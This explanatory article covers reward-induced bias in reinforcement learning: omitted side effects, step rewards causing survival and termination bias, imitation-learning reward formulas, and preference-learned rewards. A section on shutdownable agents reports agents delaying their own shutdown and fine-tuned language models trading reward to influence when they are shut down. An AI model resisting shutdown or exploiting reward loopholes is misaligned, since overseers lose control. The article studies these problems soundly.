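# Reward-induced bias in reinforcement learning: how objectives that treat actions as equal shape what agents do

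## What does a reward function say about actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to every step the agent takes. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train Go-playing programs, to cool data centres and to fine-tune language models.

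Reward functions tend to be short. One might give a point for winning or subtract a point for every second that passes. Most of the actions an agent could take are left out, but agents still develop habits as a result of these omissions. An agent may go round in circles without finishing its job, or run its motors at full power because a gentler movement earns nothing extra. Reward-induced bias is a name for such habits.

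### A grid, a vase and a goal

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

An agent moves around a grid of three rows and three columns. It starts in the left-hand cell of the middle row, and its goal is the right-hand cell of the same row. A vase stands in the centre cell and breaks if the agent walks into it. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the agent's cell and whether the vase is broken. The actions are up, down, left and right. The environment dynamics are the rules for what happens after an action. In this grid, a move shifts the agent by one cell, or leaves it where it is if the outer wall is in the way. Each action here has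 a certain outcome, but in general the dynamics give each possible next state a probability that depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, or episode. The goal is a terminal state, so the episode ends when the agent reaches it. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that, by convention, the agent then stays in an "absorbing" state forever and receives zero reward at every further step.

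Now let the reward be 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, with later ones multiplied down by the discount factor:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state. The returns of a few trajectories show what that policy does here.

| Trajectory | Moves | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 1 |
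|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Around the vase, above or below | 4 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Through the vase, then aimless wandering before the goal | 100 | 0.00003 | 1 |
| Pushing against the outer wall for ever | no end | 0 | 0 |

The optimal policy breaks the vase when the discount factor γ is 0.9. With γ = 1, all trajectories that reach the goal are equally optimal, including one that breaks the vase and then wastes ninety-eight moves.

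### Every trajectory gets a rank

A designer who writes "1 for the goal" probably has one or two of those rows in mind, but the reward function and the discount factor together rank all of them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines this ranking formally. Among trajectories with the same start, τ₁ ranks at least as high as τ₂ exactly when G(τ₁) ≥ G(τ₂), with expected returns replacing returns where chance plays a part. The paper's example is a self-driving car with three possible trajectories: a safe drive with return 10, staying parked with return 0, and a crash with return −50. That order seems right, but the same returns also determine how gambles rank. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Knox's lecture slides,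 *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use the same figures and mark the gamble as a mismatch with what people want.

This happens in published work too. Knox and four co-authors took reward functions from research papers on autonomous driving and compared two drives under each, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison. For example, if each step of progress earns +1 and a crash earns −1, a car that crashes after four steps of progress totals +3, while the parked car gets 0. Presumably none of the designers preferred crashing. They had thought about the reward for each event but had not added up the rewards for a drive that nobody wanted.

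The ranking of actions depends as much on the discount factor as on the reward. In another of Knox's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops of two steps each. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. The optimal choice switches from the left loop to the right when γ rises above 0.5, even though the rewards stay the same.

A reward function has to compare all behaviours, including those the designer never considered. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward that expresses it, and the task is often less complete. In a twelve-cell grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour but does not rank the others, such as walking into the fire or standing at the start for ever. A reward function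 gives both of these a return, so it either ranks one above the other or treats them as equal.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a goal to be expressible as a reward that depends only on the latest step, combined with a discount that may vary from step to step. The first axiom, completeness, is the assumption at work here. It requires the goal either to rank one of any two outcomes above the other or to treat them as equally good. Bowling, Martin and colleagues stress that indifference differs from having no preference. Someone may be equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, but have no answer when asked to weigh justice against mercy. Returns cannot represent that missing answer, so a designer who never thought about the vase writes the same reward function as one who does not care about vases.

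### Indifference by omission

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. *Be Considerate* (2021) makes the same argument with a more extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy coffee kills everyone in its way in the shop.

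Indifference would be mild on its own, but Amodei and colleagues point out that an indifferent agent may accept major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. In the grid above, the reward function gives the vase no weight, so the agent takes the route that saves two moves.

The obvious fix is to penalize breaking the vase. With a penalty of p, the straight path returns 0.9 − p, which is less than the detour's 0.729 when p exceeds 0.171. This requires the designer to think of the vase beforehand. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every disruption in advance, so researchers have looked for general penalties on changing the environment.

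General penalties for side effects can also treat unequal actions as equal. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) examined a penalty that depends on whether the agent can still get back to a baseline state, such as the one it started from. Any irreversible action incurs the full penalty of 1, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. They tested the penalty on a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a test suite, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box permanently into a corner. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent could later push it back but would then be standing on the other side of the box. Because neither push can be undone exactly, both receive the same penalty, and the agent takes the short route. The penalty failed on this puzzle with every baseline they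 tried. Measuring how many states become harder to reach distinguishes the two pushes, because a box in a corner closes off more states.

A reward function that makes several acceptable policies tie for best can also make an unacceptable one tie with them. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states and two actions in each, which makes four fixed policies. Suppose three are acceptable, and the fourth, which takes the second action in both states, is not. If the three acceptable policies tie for best, both actions are optimal in each state, so the fourth policy is optimal too. The designer can avoid this by giving up the tie. Slightly less reward for the second action in both states makes the acceptable policies unequal, but all three beat the fourth.

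### Four kinds of equal treatment

Equality between actions can enter an objective, or the learning that serves it, in several distinct ways.

- A step reward adds the same constant c at every time step whatever the agent does, r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + c, which can teach an agent to prolong an episode (survival bias) or to cut it short (termination bias).
- A reward with no action cost depends only on where the agent ends up, r(s, a, s′) = f(s′), without a term such as −λ‖a‖² for effort, so violent and gentle movements to the same place earn the same, and the agent may drift into bang-bang control, which uses only the largest and smallest permitted actions.
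- An entropy bonus pays the agent for choosing at random, r(s, a, s′) + αH(π(·|s)) with H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), and reaches its maximum when every action is equally likely.
- Equal credit multiplies the learning signal for every action in a run by the same number, Δθ ∝ G(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ), where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, so a useless move in a successful run gets the same weight as the decisive one.

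The step reward and the missing action cost are part of the reward function, so they directly affect how trajectories are ranked. An entropy bonus affects how policies are ranked, because entropy depends on the probabilities of the available actions and can't be calculated from the chosen action alone. Giving actions equal credit is part of the learning rule, so it affects how the agent improves without changing the ranking.

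### What counts as reward-induced bias

Reward-induced bias is a regular pattern in an agent's trajectories that the intended task does not require and that changes when someone changes the reward. The intended task is what the designer wants the agent to do, which may differ from what the reward function rewards.

The broken vase meets the definition. An agent that follows the optimal policy for γ = 0.9 breaks the vase in every run, although it could reach the goal without doing so, and a penalty above 0.171 stops it. The agent also never leaves the grid, but this does not meet the definition, because the walls keep it there whatever the reward. The definition has to refer to the intended task. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent whose job is to make an omelette has to break eggs. Breaking eggs and breaking vases both do irreversible damage, and an observer can tell which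 is part of the task only by knowing what the designer wanted.

"Reward-induced bias" has no settled technical definition, and similar phrases in the literature mean other things. "Reward bias" has a narrower meaning in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations and is rewarded for fooling a classifier trained to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues use the term for the effect of the reward formula's sign. One common formula never gives a negative reward, which favours long episodes, and another never gives a positive reward, which favours short ones, almost regardless of what the expert did. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias, while *Reward function shape exploration in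 adversarial imitation learning* (2021) calls the second "penalty bias".

Statistical bias, by contrast, is a systematic error in an estimate. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (2021) describes a "reinforcement bias" of this kind, which arises when the rewards an agent observes contain noise that does not average out to zero. Social bias, the unfair treatment of groups of people, is different again. Because "bias" has so many meanings, a note on *Rigged reward learning*, a post about agents that influence which reward function they are given, uses "rigging" instead.

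### The best policy and the trained agent

"This reward makes agents break vases" can mean two things. One is that the optimal policy under the reward breaks the vase. This is a mathematical claim about a ranking, and the table above is enough to decide it. The other is that agents trained on the reward break the vase, which is an empirical claim about a learning algorithm with limited experience. Neither claim implies the other. For example, an agent that found the lower detour by chance early in training and explored little afterwards may never discover that the straight path gives more reward.

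Amodei and colleagues distinguish accidents caused by a wrong objective from those that can also happen under the right one, because the agent's data were poor or its model too limited. A wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. The two kinds of accident need different remedies, since more training only brings an agent with a bad reward closer to that reward's optimum.

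A change to the reward can also affect how an agent learns without changing the optimal policy. In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward shifts the value of every action by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the best action stays the same. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains why the shift still affects learning. A neural network typically starts with value estimates near zero. If b is −1 and γ is 0.9, all the true values fall by 10, so actions the agent has not yet tried look too good and it tries them. A positive constant has the opposite effect. In a toy problem, a negative shift sped up Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action) enough to beat a technique designed for exploration. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement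 Learning* (2025) reports a related effect in Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. The constant was part of an extra reward meant to guide learning, and its size affected how reliably agents reached the best policies.

Experiments that Knox describes show most clearly how much a reward function's effect depends on the learner. In these experiments, an agent has to find food and water in a small world. The researchers scored many reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed, then repeated the scoring under other learning conditions. The resulting rankings were uncorrelated or only slightly correlated. In a user study, one expert first tried a reward function that led to a mean score of 138,092 with a particular deep-learning algorithm, but finally chose another that led to 1,031 with the same algorithm. Results from one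 algorithm are therefore weak evidence of how good a reward function is.

The discount factor can also make the agent's objective differ from the designer's. Knox distinguishes the γ that belongs to the problem, which defines the true return, from the γ inside the learning algorithm, which practitioners often set lower to keep training stable. Suppose the designer of the vase grid specifies γ = 1. Every route to the goal then returns 1, so the designer's objective doesn't favor breaking the vase. If the algorithm runs with γ = 0.9, the values in the other column of the table apply. The straight path through the vase is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.729, so the agent learns to break the vase.

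## How does an equal reward for every step change when an agent stops?

Suppose a designer adds the same number c to the reward at every step, whatever the agent does. An episode of T steps then gains

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or simply cT when γ = 1. The gain depends on the length of the episode and on nothing else. If all episodes have the same length, every return moves by the same amount and the ranking of trajectories stays as it was. If the agent can influence when the episode ends, the constant acts as a preference about length. A positive c favours long episodes, and a negative c favours short ones.

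The constant has this effect because the agent stops receiving it when the episode ends. By the usual convention, the agent then enters an absorbing state with zero reward. If that state also gave a reward of c at every step, the rewards after the end would add γᵀc/(1 − γ), and every trajectory would gain c/(1 − γ) in total, regardless of its length. As in a task that never ends, this equal gain would not change which trajectories the agent prefers. Whether a step reward is high or low therefore depends on how it compares with the zero reward after the end, which is also part of the reward function.

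### A corridor with two ways out

An agent stands in a corridor. The goal, eight steps to its right, gives a reward of 5. An exit two steps to its left gives no reward. Reaching either one ends the episode, but the agent can also pace back and forth indefinitely. The intended task is to reach the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

| Step reward c | Straight to the goal (5 + 8c) | Out by the exit (2c) | Pacing for ever | Best choice |
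|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.2 | no upper limit | pace |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | goal, at any speed |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | no lower limit | goal |
| −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.4 | no lower limit | goal |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | no lower limit | exit |

Going to the goal gives a higher return than taking the exit when 5 + 8c > 2c, which means c > −5/6. Pacing gives a higher return than either when c > 0. With the goal reward fixed at 5, the optimal policy is therefore to pace if c is positive, go to the goal if c is between −5/6 and 0, and take the exit if c is below −5/6. The pacing is survival bias, and the early exit is termination bias.

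The lower limit depends on where the agent starts. An agent prefers a goal worth R at distance L to a worthless exit at distance l when c > −R/(L − l). One cell further to the right, the goal is seven steps away and the exit three, so the limit falls to −5/4. With c = −1, an agent takes the exit from the original cell but goes to the goal from the cell to its right, so a designer who tested only the second starting position would miss the problem.

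Discounting weakens survival bias because it limits the total reward for loitering to c/(1 − γ). An agent standing next to the goal compares 5 + c for entering it with c/(1 − γ) for staying in the corridor. It stays if c is greater than 5(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.56 for γ = 0.9 but only about 0.05 for γ = 0.99. Practitioners tend to use values near 0.99. At that value, a step reward one hundredth the size of the goal's is just small enough for the agent to enter the goal, but one fiftieth makes it loiter forever.

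### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

The designer chooses c in the corridor, but nobody chooses it in adversarial imitation learning, which is probably why the problem took some time to attract attention there. The agent has to fool a classifier, called the discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. A formula then turns D into a reward. The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it contains a hidden bonus for every step, while log D is never positive, so it contains a hidden penalty.

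Kostrikov and colleagues showed the effect of the hidden bonus with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again, and only then to the goal. The opening move makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looper's, so the best possible discriminator gives it D = 1/2, for a reward of about 0.301. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the looper's, which gives D = 2/3 and a reward of about 0.477. The expert never moves back, so that step earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

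- Expert: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77
- Looper: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

These figures use base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms would multiply every figure by about 2.3 without changing their order. With these rewards, the expert's path has the highest discounted return only if γ is below about 0.73.

Jena and colleagues derived a similar condition for an expert path of any length. Their idealized discriminator gives a reward of R for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other. One step before the end, an agent can finish and collect R, or it can alternate wrong and right actions forever for discounted rewards of 0, γR, 0, γ³R and so on, which total γR/(1 − γ²). Looping is at least as good as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ ≥ 0.618.

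A hidden bonus can also look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They froze the discriminator at D = 0.5, so every step gave the same positive reward and the agent had no demonstrations to learn from. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Much of the task on Hopper is keeping the episode going. The same reward formula failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

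The fix was to learn the reward after the end of an episode instead of assuming it was zero. A marker added to the state showed whether the episode was over, so the discriminator could learn a reward for the absorbing state like any other. If the expert finishes faster than the agent, the absorbing state appears more often in the expert's data, and the learned reward encourages the agent to finish. With this change, the arm learned its tasks.

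Jena and colleagues objected that, with a single absorbing state, an agent that ends the episode by failing enters the same state as one that succeeds, and may collect the same large reward there. They tested this on five small grid tasks. In two of them, an empty room and a room with a locked door, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three can also end in failure. In one, the agent must open the red one of four doors, but opening any door ends the episode. In another, it must open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In the last, it must avoid lava. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task.

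| Reward for each step | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative, −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Never positive, log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant penalty, log 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Either sign, log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

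In the first row, which shows survival bias, the episodes ran to the time limit. With a constant penalty, the agent solves the empty room every time, even though the penalty contains no information about the expert, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalty. When there is a quicker way to end the episode, the agent takes it. With four doors, it goes to the nearest, which is red about a quarter of the time. In the task with two doors in order, it never succeeded.

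The last row shows the remedy that Jena and colleagues proposed, a reward that can be positive or negative, so that the agent receives a negative reward for each wrong action in a loop. If each wrong action earns −R, looping from the last step before the end is worth −R/(1 + γ), while finishing is worth R, so finishing is better for every γ. A similar comparison rules out ending early by a wrong action. The experiments fit this account, but each figure comes from only three random seeds with 20 runs each, and the gap between the last row and the second is small given that evidence. The low scores for the learned absorbing-state reward also come from a version that Jena and colleagues reimplemented with a different kind of learning algorithm from the original.

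A larger comparison, *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found different results. It tested eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, with five demonstrations each in the main test. The never-negative formula did well on all six. The either-sign and never-positive formulas scored about zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where the episode ends if the robot falls over. The study concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought and that bias towards ending early is much more common.

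The constant-shift formula explains much of this pattern. In the standard versions of HalfCheetah and Reacher, two of the six tasks, every episode lasts the same number of steps, so a hidden constant adds the same total to each episode and doesn't change which behavior earns the most reward. All eight formulas scored between 1.09 and 1.11 on HalfCheetah and between 0.89 and 0.92 on Reacher, where 1 is roughly full success. On Hopper, where episode length varies, scores ranged from about 0 to 1.01. The low rate of survival bias is also partly due to the choice of tasks, since a bonus for staying in the episode helps a robot that has to stay upright.

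The either-sign formula failed despite Jena and colleagues' proof, which assumes a discriminator that recognizes expert actions perfectly and an agent able to perform them. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy agent from the expert. Nearly all rewards are then negative, even though the formula allows both signs, and the agent learns to end the episode. The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, the same formula worked very well with one standard algorithm (TD3) and poorly with another (PPO).

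### Why designers charge for time

Designers use step penalties despite the risk of termination bias, partly because a penalty makes the shortest route the best one when γ = 1, whereas rewarding only the goal leaves all routes tied. Penalties can also speed up learning. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, trace this finding to Koenig and Simmons (1993), who compared two reward functions for reaching a goal. One gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other gave a reward of −1 for every step until the goal. Both have the same optimal policy if the goal is the only way to end the episode.

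A goal reward and a step penalty differ in what an agent learns before it first reaches the goal. If its value estimates start at zero, the goal reward leaves them unchanged until then, so the agent moves at random. The penalty lowers the estimates for actions the agent has tried, as a negative shift does in a task that never ends. Untried actions then look better, so the agent searches systematically. Koenig and Simmons found that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward. Under the penalty, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

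Sowerby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. They measured the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. When the gap is small, the agent has trouble telling the two apart while its estimates are still rough. The gap was about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the penalty, and the agent learned faster with the penalty. The penalty's gap follows from the formula at the start of this section. One wasted step lengthens the episode from T to T + 1 steps, which lowers the return by γᵀ, and with T = 59 this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485.

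A step penalty is simplest to use on a chain with a single ending, because the agent can end the episode sooner only by reaching the goal sooner. Sowerby and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for the reward values between −1 and 1 that make learning fastest. On the chain, the best step penalty it found was the largest allowed, −1. On a grid where the agent could also end the episode by falling into lava, the best values it found were −1 for the lava, 0.61 for the goal and only −0.0223 per step. These values led to slightly faster learning than a textbook's values for the same grid (88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps, against 83,666). A penalty that is safe in one environment may be far too large in another with a second exit. Potential-based shaping, explained in a later section, can speed up learning without this risk under certain conditions.

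### Rewards learned from comparisons leave the constant open

Many designers do not write a reward function at all. They show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which clip is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. Developers of language models use a version of this method. The usual statistical model assumes that people compare the sums of rewards in the two clips:

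P(clip 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the two sums. The clips in a pair normally have the same length. Adding c to every step of two three-step clips adds 3c to both sums, and the difference S₁ − S₂ stays the same. However many comparisons people make, the data fit every value of c equally well.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that if the true reward is −1 per step until the goal, the reward fitted to the comparisons could just as well be +1 per step, and the best policy under that reward avoids the goal forever. In the corridor, the same comparisons would fit c = −1, which leads the agent to the exit, c = −0.5, which leads it to the goal, and c = 0.5, which leads it to pace endlessly.

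Knox and colleagues ran into the problem with real data. Volunteers recruited online compared three-step clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where the reward is +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 for each step on plain road. From 1,437 of these comparisons, the usual model learned a reward whose best policy scored −12.7, on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is the score of purely random movement. To confirm the cause, they removed from the full data set only the pairs in which a clip ended early, and the score was again −12.7. With those pairs included, the usual model could learn near-optimal behaviour.

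Clips that end early help because the comparison then includes the zero reward after the end. If one clip has three ordinary steps and the other has two steps followed by one in the absorbing state, a constant c adds 3c to the first and 2c to the second, so it no longer cancels. The method requires the designer to fix the absorbing state's reward at zero, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. Someone who thinks that a finished robot could do another useful job may not value the time after the end at zero. Other researchers normalize the learned reward, penalize large values, or make all episodes equally long. Each of these choices is also a decision about c, though researchers seldom discuss it as one.

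The same 2022 work offers a different model, in which people compare clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. A constant c that changes which decisions are best also changes the regret, so the comparisons now carry information about c. On the data where the usual model scored −12.7, the regret model scored 0.999. This improvement depends on people being able to recognize good decisions, which is easier on a small grid than in most real work.

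In a follow-up from the same group, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the comparisons reflect regret but the learner still assumes they reflect sums of rewards. The learned function then approximates how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, but it can affect one that treats the scores as rewards to add up over time. Whether that second agent stops depends on the best loop, the most rewarding sequence of steps that brings it back to where it started. If the best loop has a positive sum, the agent can repeat it for unlimited return and never stops. If the sum is negative, the agent always ends the episode.

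This rule also covers rewards that vary from step to step. The corridor is a special case in which the rewards for one pace right and one pace left sum to 2c. Knox and his co-authors tested the rule in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. In 1,005 runs, the two ways of using the learned function performed equally well. In 73 of the other 75, the difference was in the predicted direction. So the constant often did no harm on these grids, but when something did go wrong, the reason was nearly always a bias for or against ending the episode. Adding steps from the absorbing state to the training data moved the learned values towards zero but did not completely remove the bias.

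### Training an agent to be neutral about length

Most of the work described so far tries to give an agent the right preference about when to stop. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024, revised May 2026), Thornley, Roman and colleagues instead try to give an agent no preference about when to stop. They worry that a capable agent with the wrong goals might resist being shut down, since a longer run gives it more time to pursue those goals. They want an agent that has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

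Thornley and colleagues want an agent that goes on choosing either length even when one of them becomes slightly better. They define preference by behaviour. An agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random, and has a preference if it always chooses the same one. A well-chosen step reward cannot produce such an agent. In the corridor, the goal and the exit tie exactly at c = −5/6, but they no longer tie if the goal's reward is 5.1 instead of 5.

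Their method makes the reward depend on what the agent did in earlier runs. The agent plays a series of short runs in the same grid. In run number i, a coin of value v pays

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length. Dividing by m puts long and short runs on the same scale.

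Suppose a run can have one of two lengths, λ = 0.9, and eight of the first ten runs were long. Another long run multiplies the agent's reward by 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. The more often the agent repeats a length, the less reward it gets for repeating it again. The agent cannot keep count and alternate, because every run looks the same to it, so its best policy is to choose the length at random with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time it has. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy does this whenever the series has more than one run.

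In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, but it needs a long run to reach a coin worth 3. Ten agents trained with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, and all were scored on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the choice of length, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lengths are equally likely. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

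| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Neutral about length | 0.9945 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 means the agent presses the button about 97 times in 100, and 0.9945 means a split of about 54 to 46. The ordinary reward gives the agent nothing for each step. Agents trained with it prolonged the run because the better coin was further away, so an agent can delay its own shutdown even when c is exactly zero. Agents trained with the new reward learned to collect coins about as quickly as those trained with the ordinary one.

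In a real task nobody would know m, the most that an agent could achieve in a given time. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by m in another grid, where they fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.1 to 10. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 throughout, but an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 can still choose one length almost nine times out of ten.

An agent that chooses the length of its run at random may still resist shutdown. Outside a grid, its actions mostly change the probability of being shut down at a given time. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that a lack of preference between lengths, together with further conditions, implies a form of neutrality in these uncertain cases too. Thornley and colleagues compare the agent to a person who decides something by tossing a coin. It would make little sense for that person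 to also pay to have the coin weighted, and likewise an agent that picks lengths at random should not give anything up to make one of them more likely. They call the argument plausible but "somewhat speculative", since it rests on assumptions about how advanced agents will choose.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, using the same kind of reward to train neural-network agents and to fine-tune two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a setting unlike their training, the language models could give something up to influence when they were shut down. Before the training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Afterwards, the probabilities were 0.30 and 0.23. An agent that was neutral in the intended sense would never make that trade, so the training carried over only partly to the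 new setting.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents give up too much reward. Usefulness compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the length it chose, so an agent that collects 2 in a short run gets the top score even though it could have collected 3 in a long one. In the example above, a perfectly neutral agent averages 2.5 per run, while an ordinary one gets 3. Increasing the reward at the end of the longer run would widen this gap without limit, at least for a fully neutral agent. Thornley and colleagues describe the cost of their method as small because training takes no longer, whereas Thorstad counts the reward that the agent gives up.

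Thornley and colleagues accept this loss deliberately, because an agent that always took the longer run to collect more would have the preference they want to remove. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown when it matters. Thorstad argues that the case for expecting such resistance needs stronger assumptions and more evidence than its supporters have given.

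## How does an agent move when every action costs the same?

On a large grid, an agent can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and every step costs 1. The goal is six cells to the right, and reaching it ends the episode. If each cell is a metre wide, the straight path is 6 metres long. The agent could also zigzag, alternating up-right and down-right steps. Each diagonal step covers √2 ≈ 1.41 metres, so the zigzag is about 8.5 metres long, but it also takes six steps, so the two paths have the same return under any discount factor.

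141 paths reach the goal in six steps. All of them are optimal but only one is straight, so the path a trained agent takes depends on how its learning algorithm breaks ties, which a later section covers. If a diagonal step carried √2 times the penalty of a straight step, the straight path would be the only optimal one. Equal penalties are correct for a chess king, because a diagonal move uses one turn like any other, but for a battery-powered delivery robot they leave out the extra energy that a longer diagonal step uses.

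Giving every step the same penalty can also lead to rough handling. Nagpal, Unni Krishnan and Yu (2020), in *Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training*, trained a simulated robot arm to carry a block to a target. The standard reward applied the same penalty at every step until the block arrived. If the block or the target lay on the table, the gripper tended to press down on the table, which carried no extra penalty. Another version added fixed penalties of 5, 2.5 and 1 for being out of line with the goal along each of the three axes. Lining up on an axis removed its penalty, but getting closer did not reduce it, and the arm moved along one axis at a time. When the penalties were ten times larger, the arm did not move along the vertical axis at all.

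### The best force under three costs

A motor can apply any force within a range, say from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). To find the best force at each moment, engineers use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from the 1950s. A push affects the immediate reward and, by changing the state, the reward the agent can collect later. Suppose each part of the state, such as position or speed, has a weight equal to how much future reward would rise per small increase in that part. Under the principle, the action at every moment of a best trajectory maximizes the immediate reward plus the weighted sum of the rates at which the parts of the state change. This turns a problem about a whole trajectory into a small problem at each moment. However, a trajectory can satisfy this condition without being the best.

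Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, apply the principle to systems in which doubling the force doubles its effect:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1.

Here f describes how the state changes without any force, and g how strongly the force a changes it. The agent collects r(s) − c(a) per unit of time, where c is the action cost. If p stands for the prices, the best action at each moment maximizes

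r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a).

Only two terms depend on the action a. Let b = p·g(s) be the future reward that one more unit of force would bring. The best action then maximizes b·a − c(a), so it depends on the cost function c.

- With no cost, b·a is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end of the range. The best action is 1 when b is positive and −1 when b is negative, however small b is. This is bang-bang control.
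- With a cost of |a|, as for a thruster that burns fuel in proportion to its force, a forward push is worth (b − 1)a. The best action is full force when b is above 1, full reverse when b is below −1, and nothing in between.
- With a cost of a², the slope of b·a − a² is b − 2a, which is zero at a = b/2. The best force grows in proportion to b and reaches the limit when b is 2 or −2.

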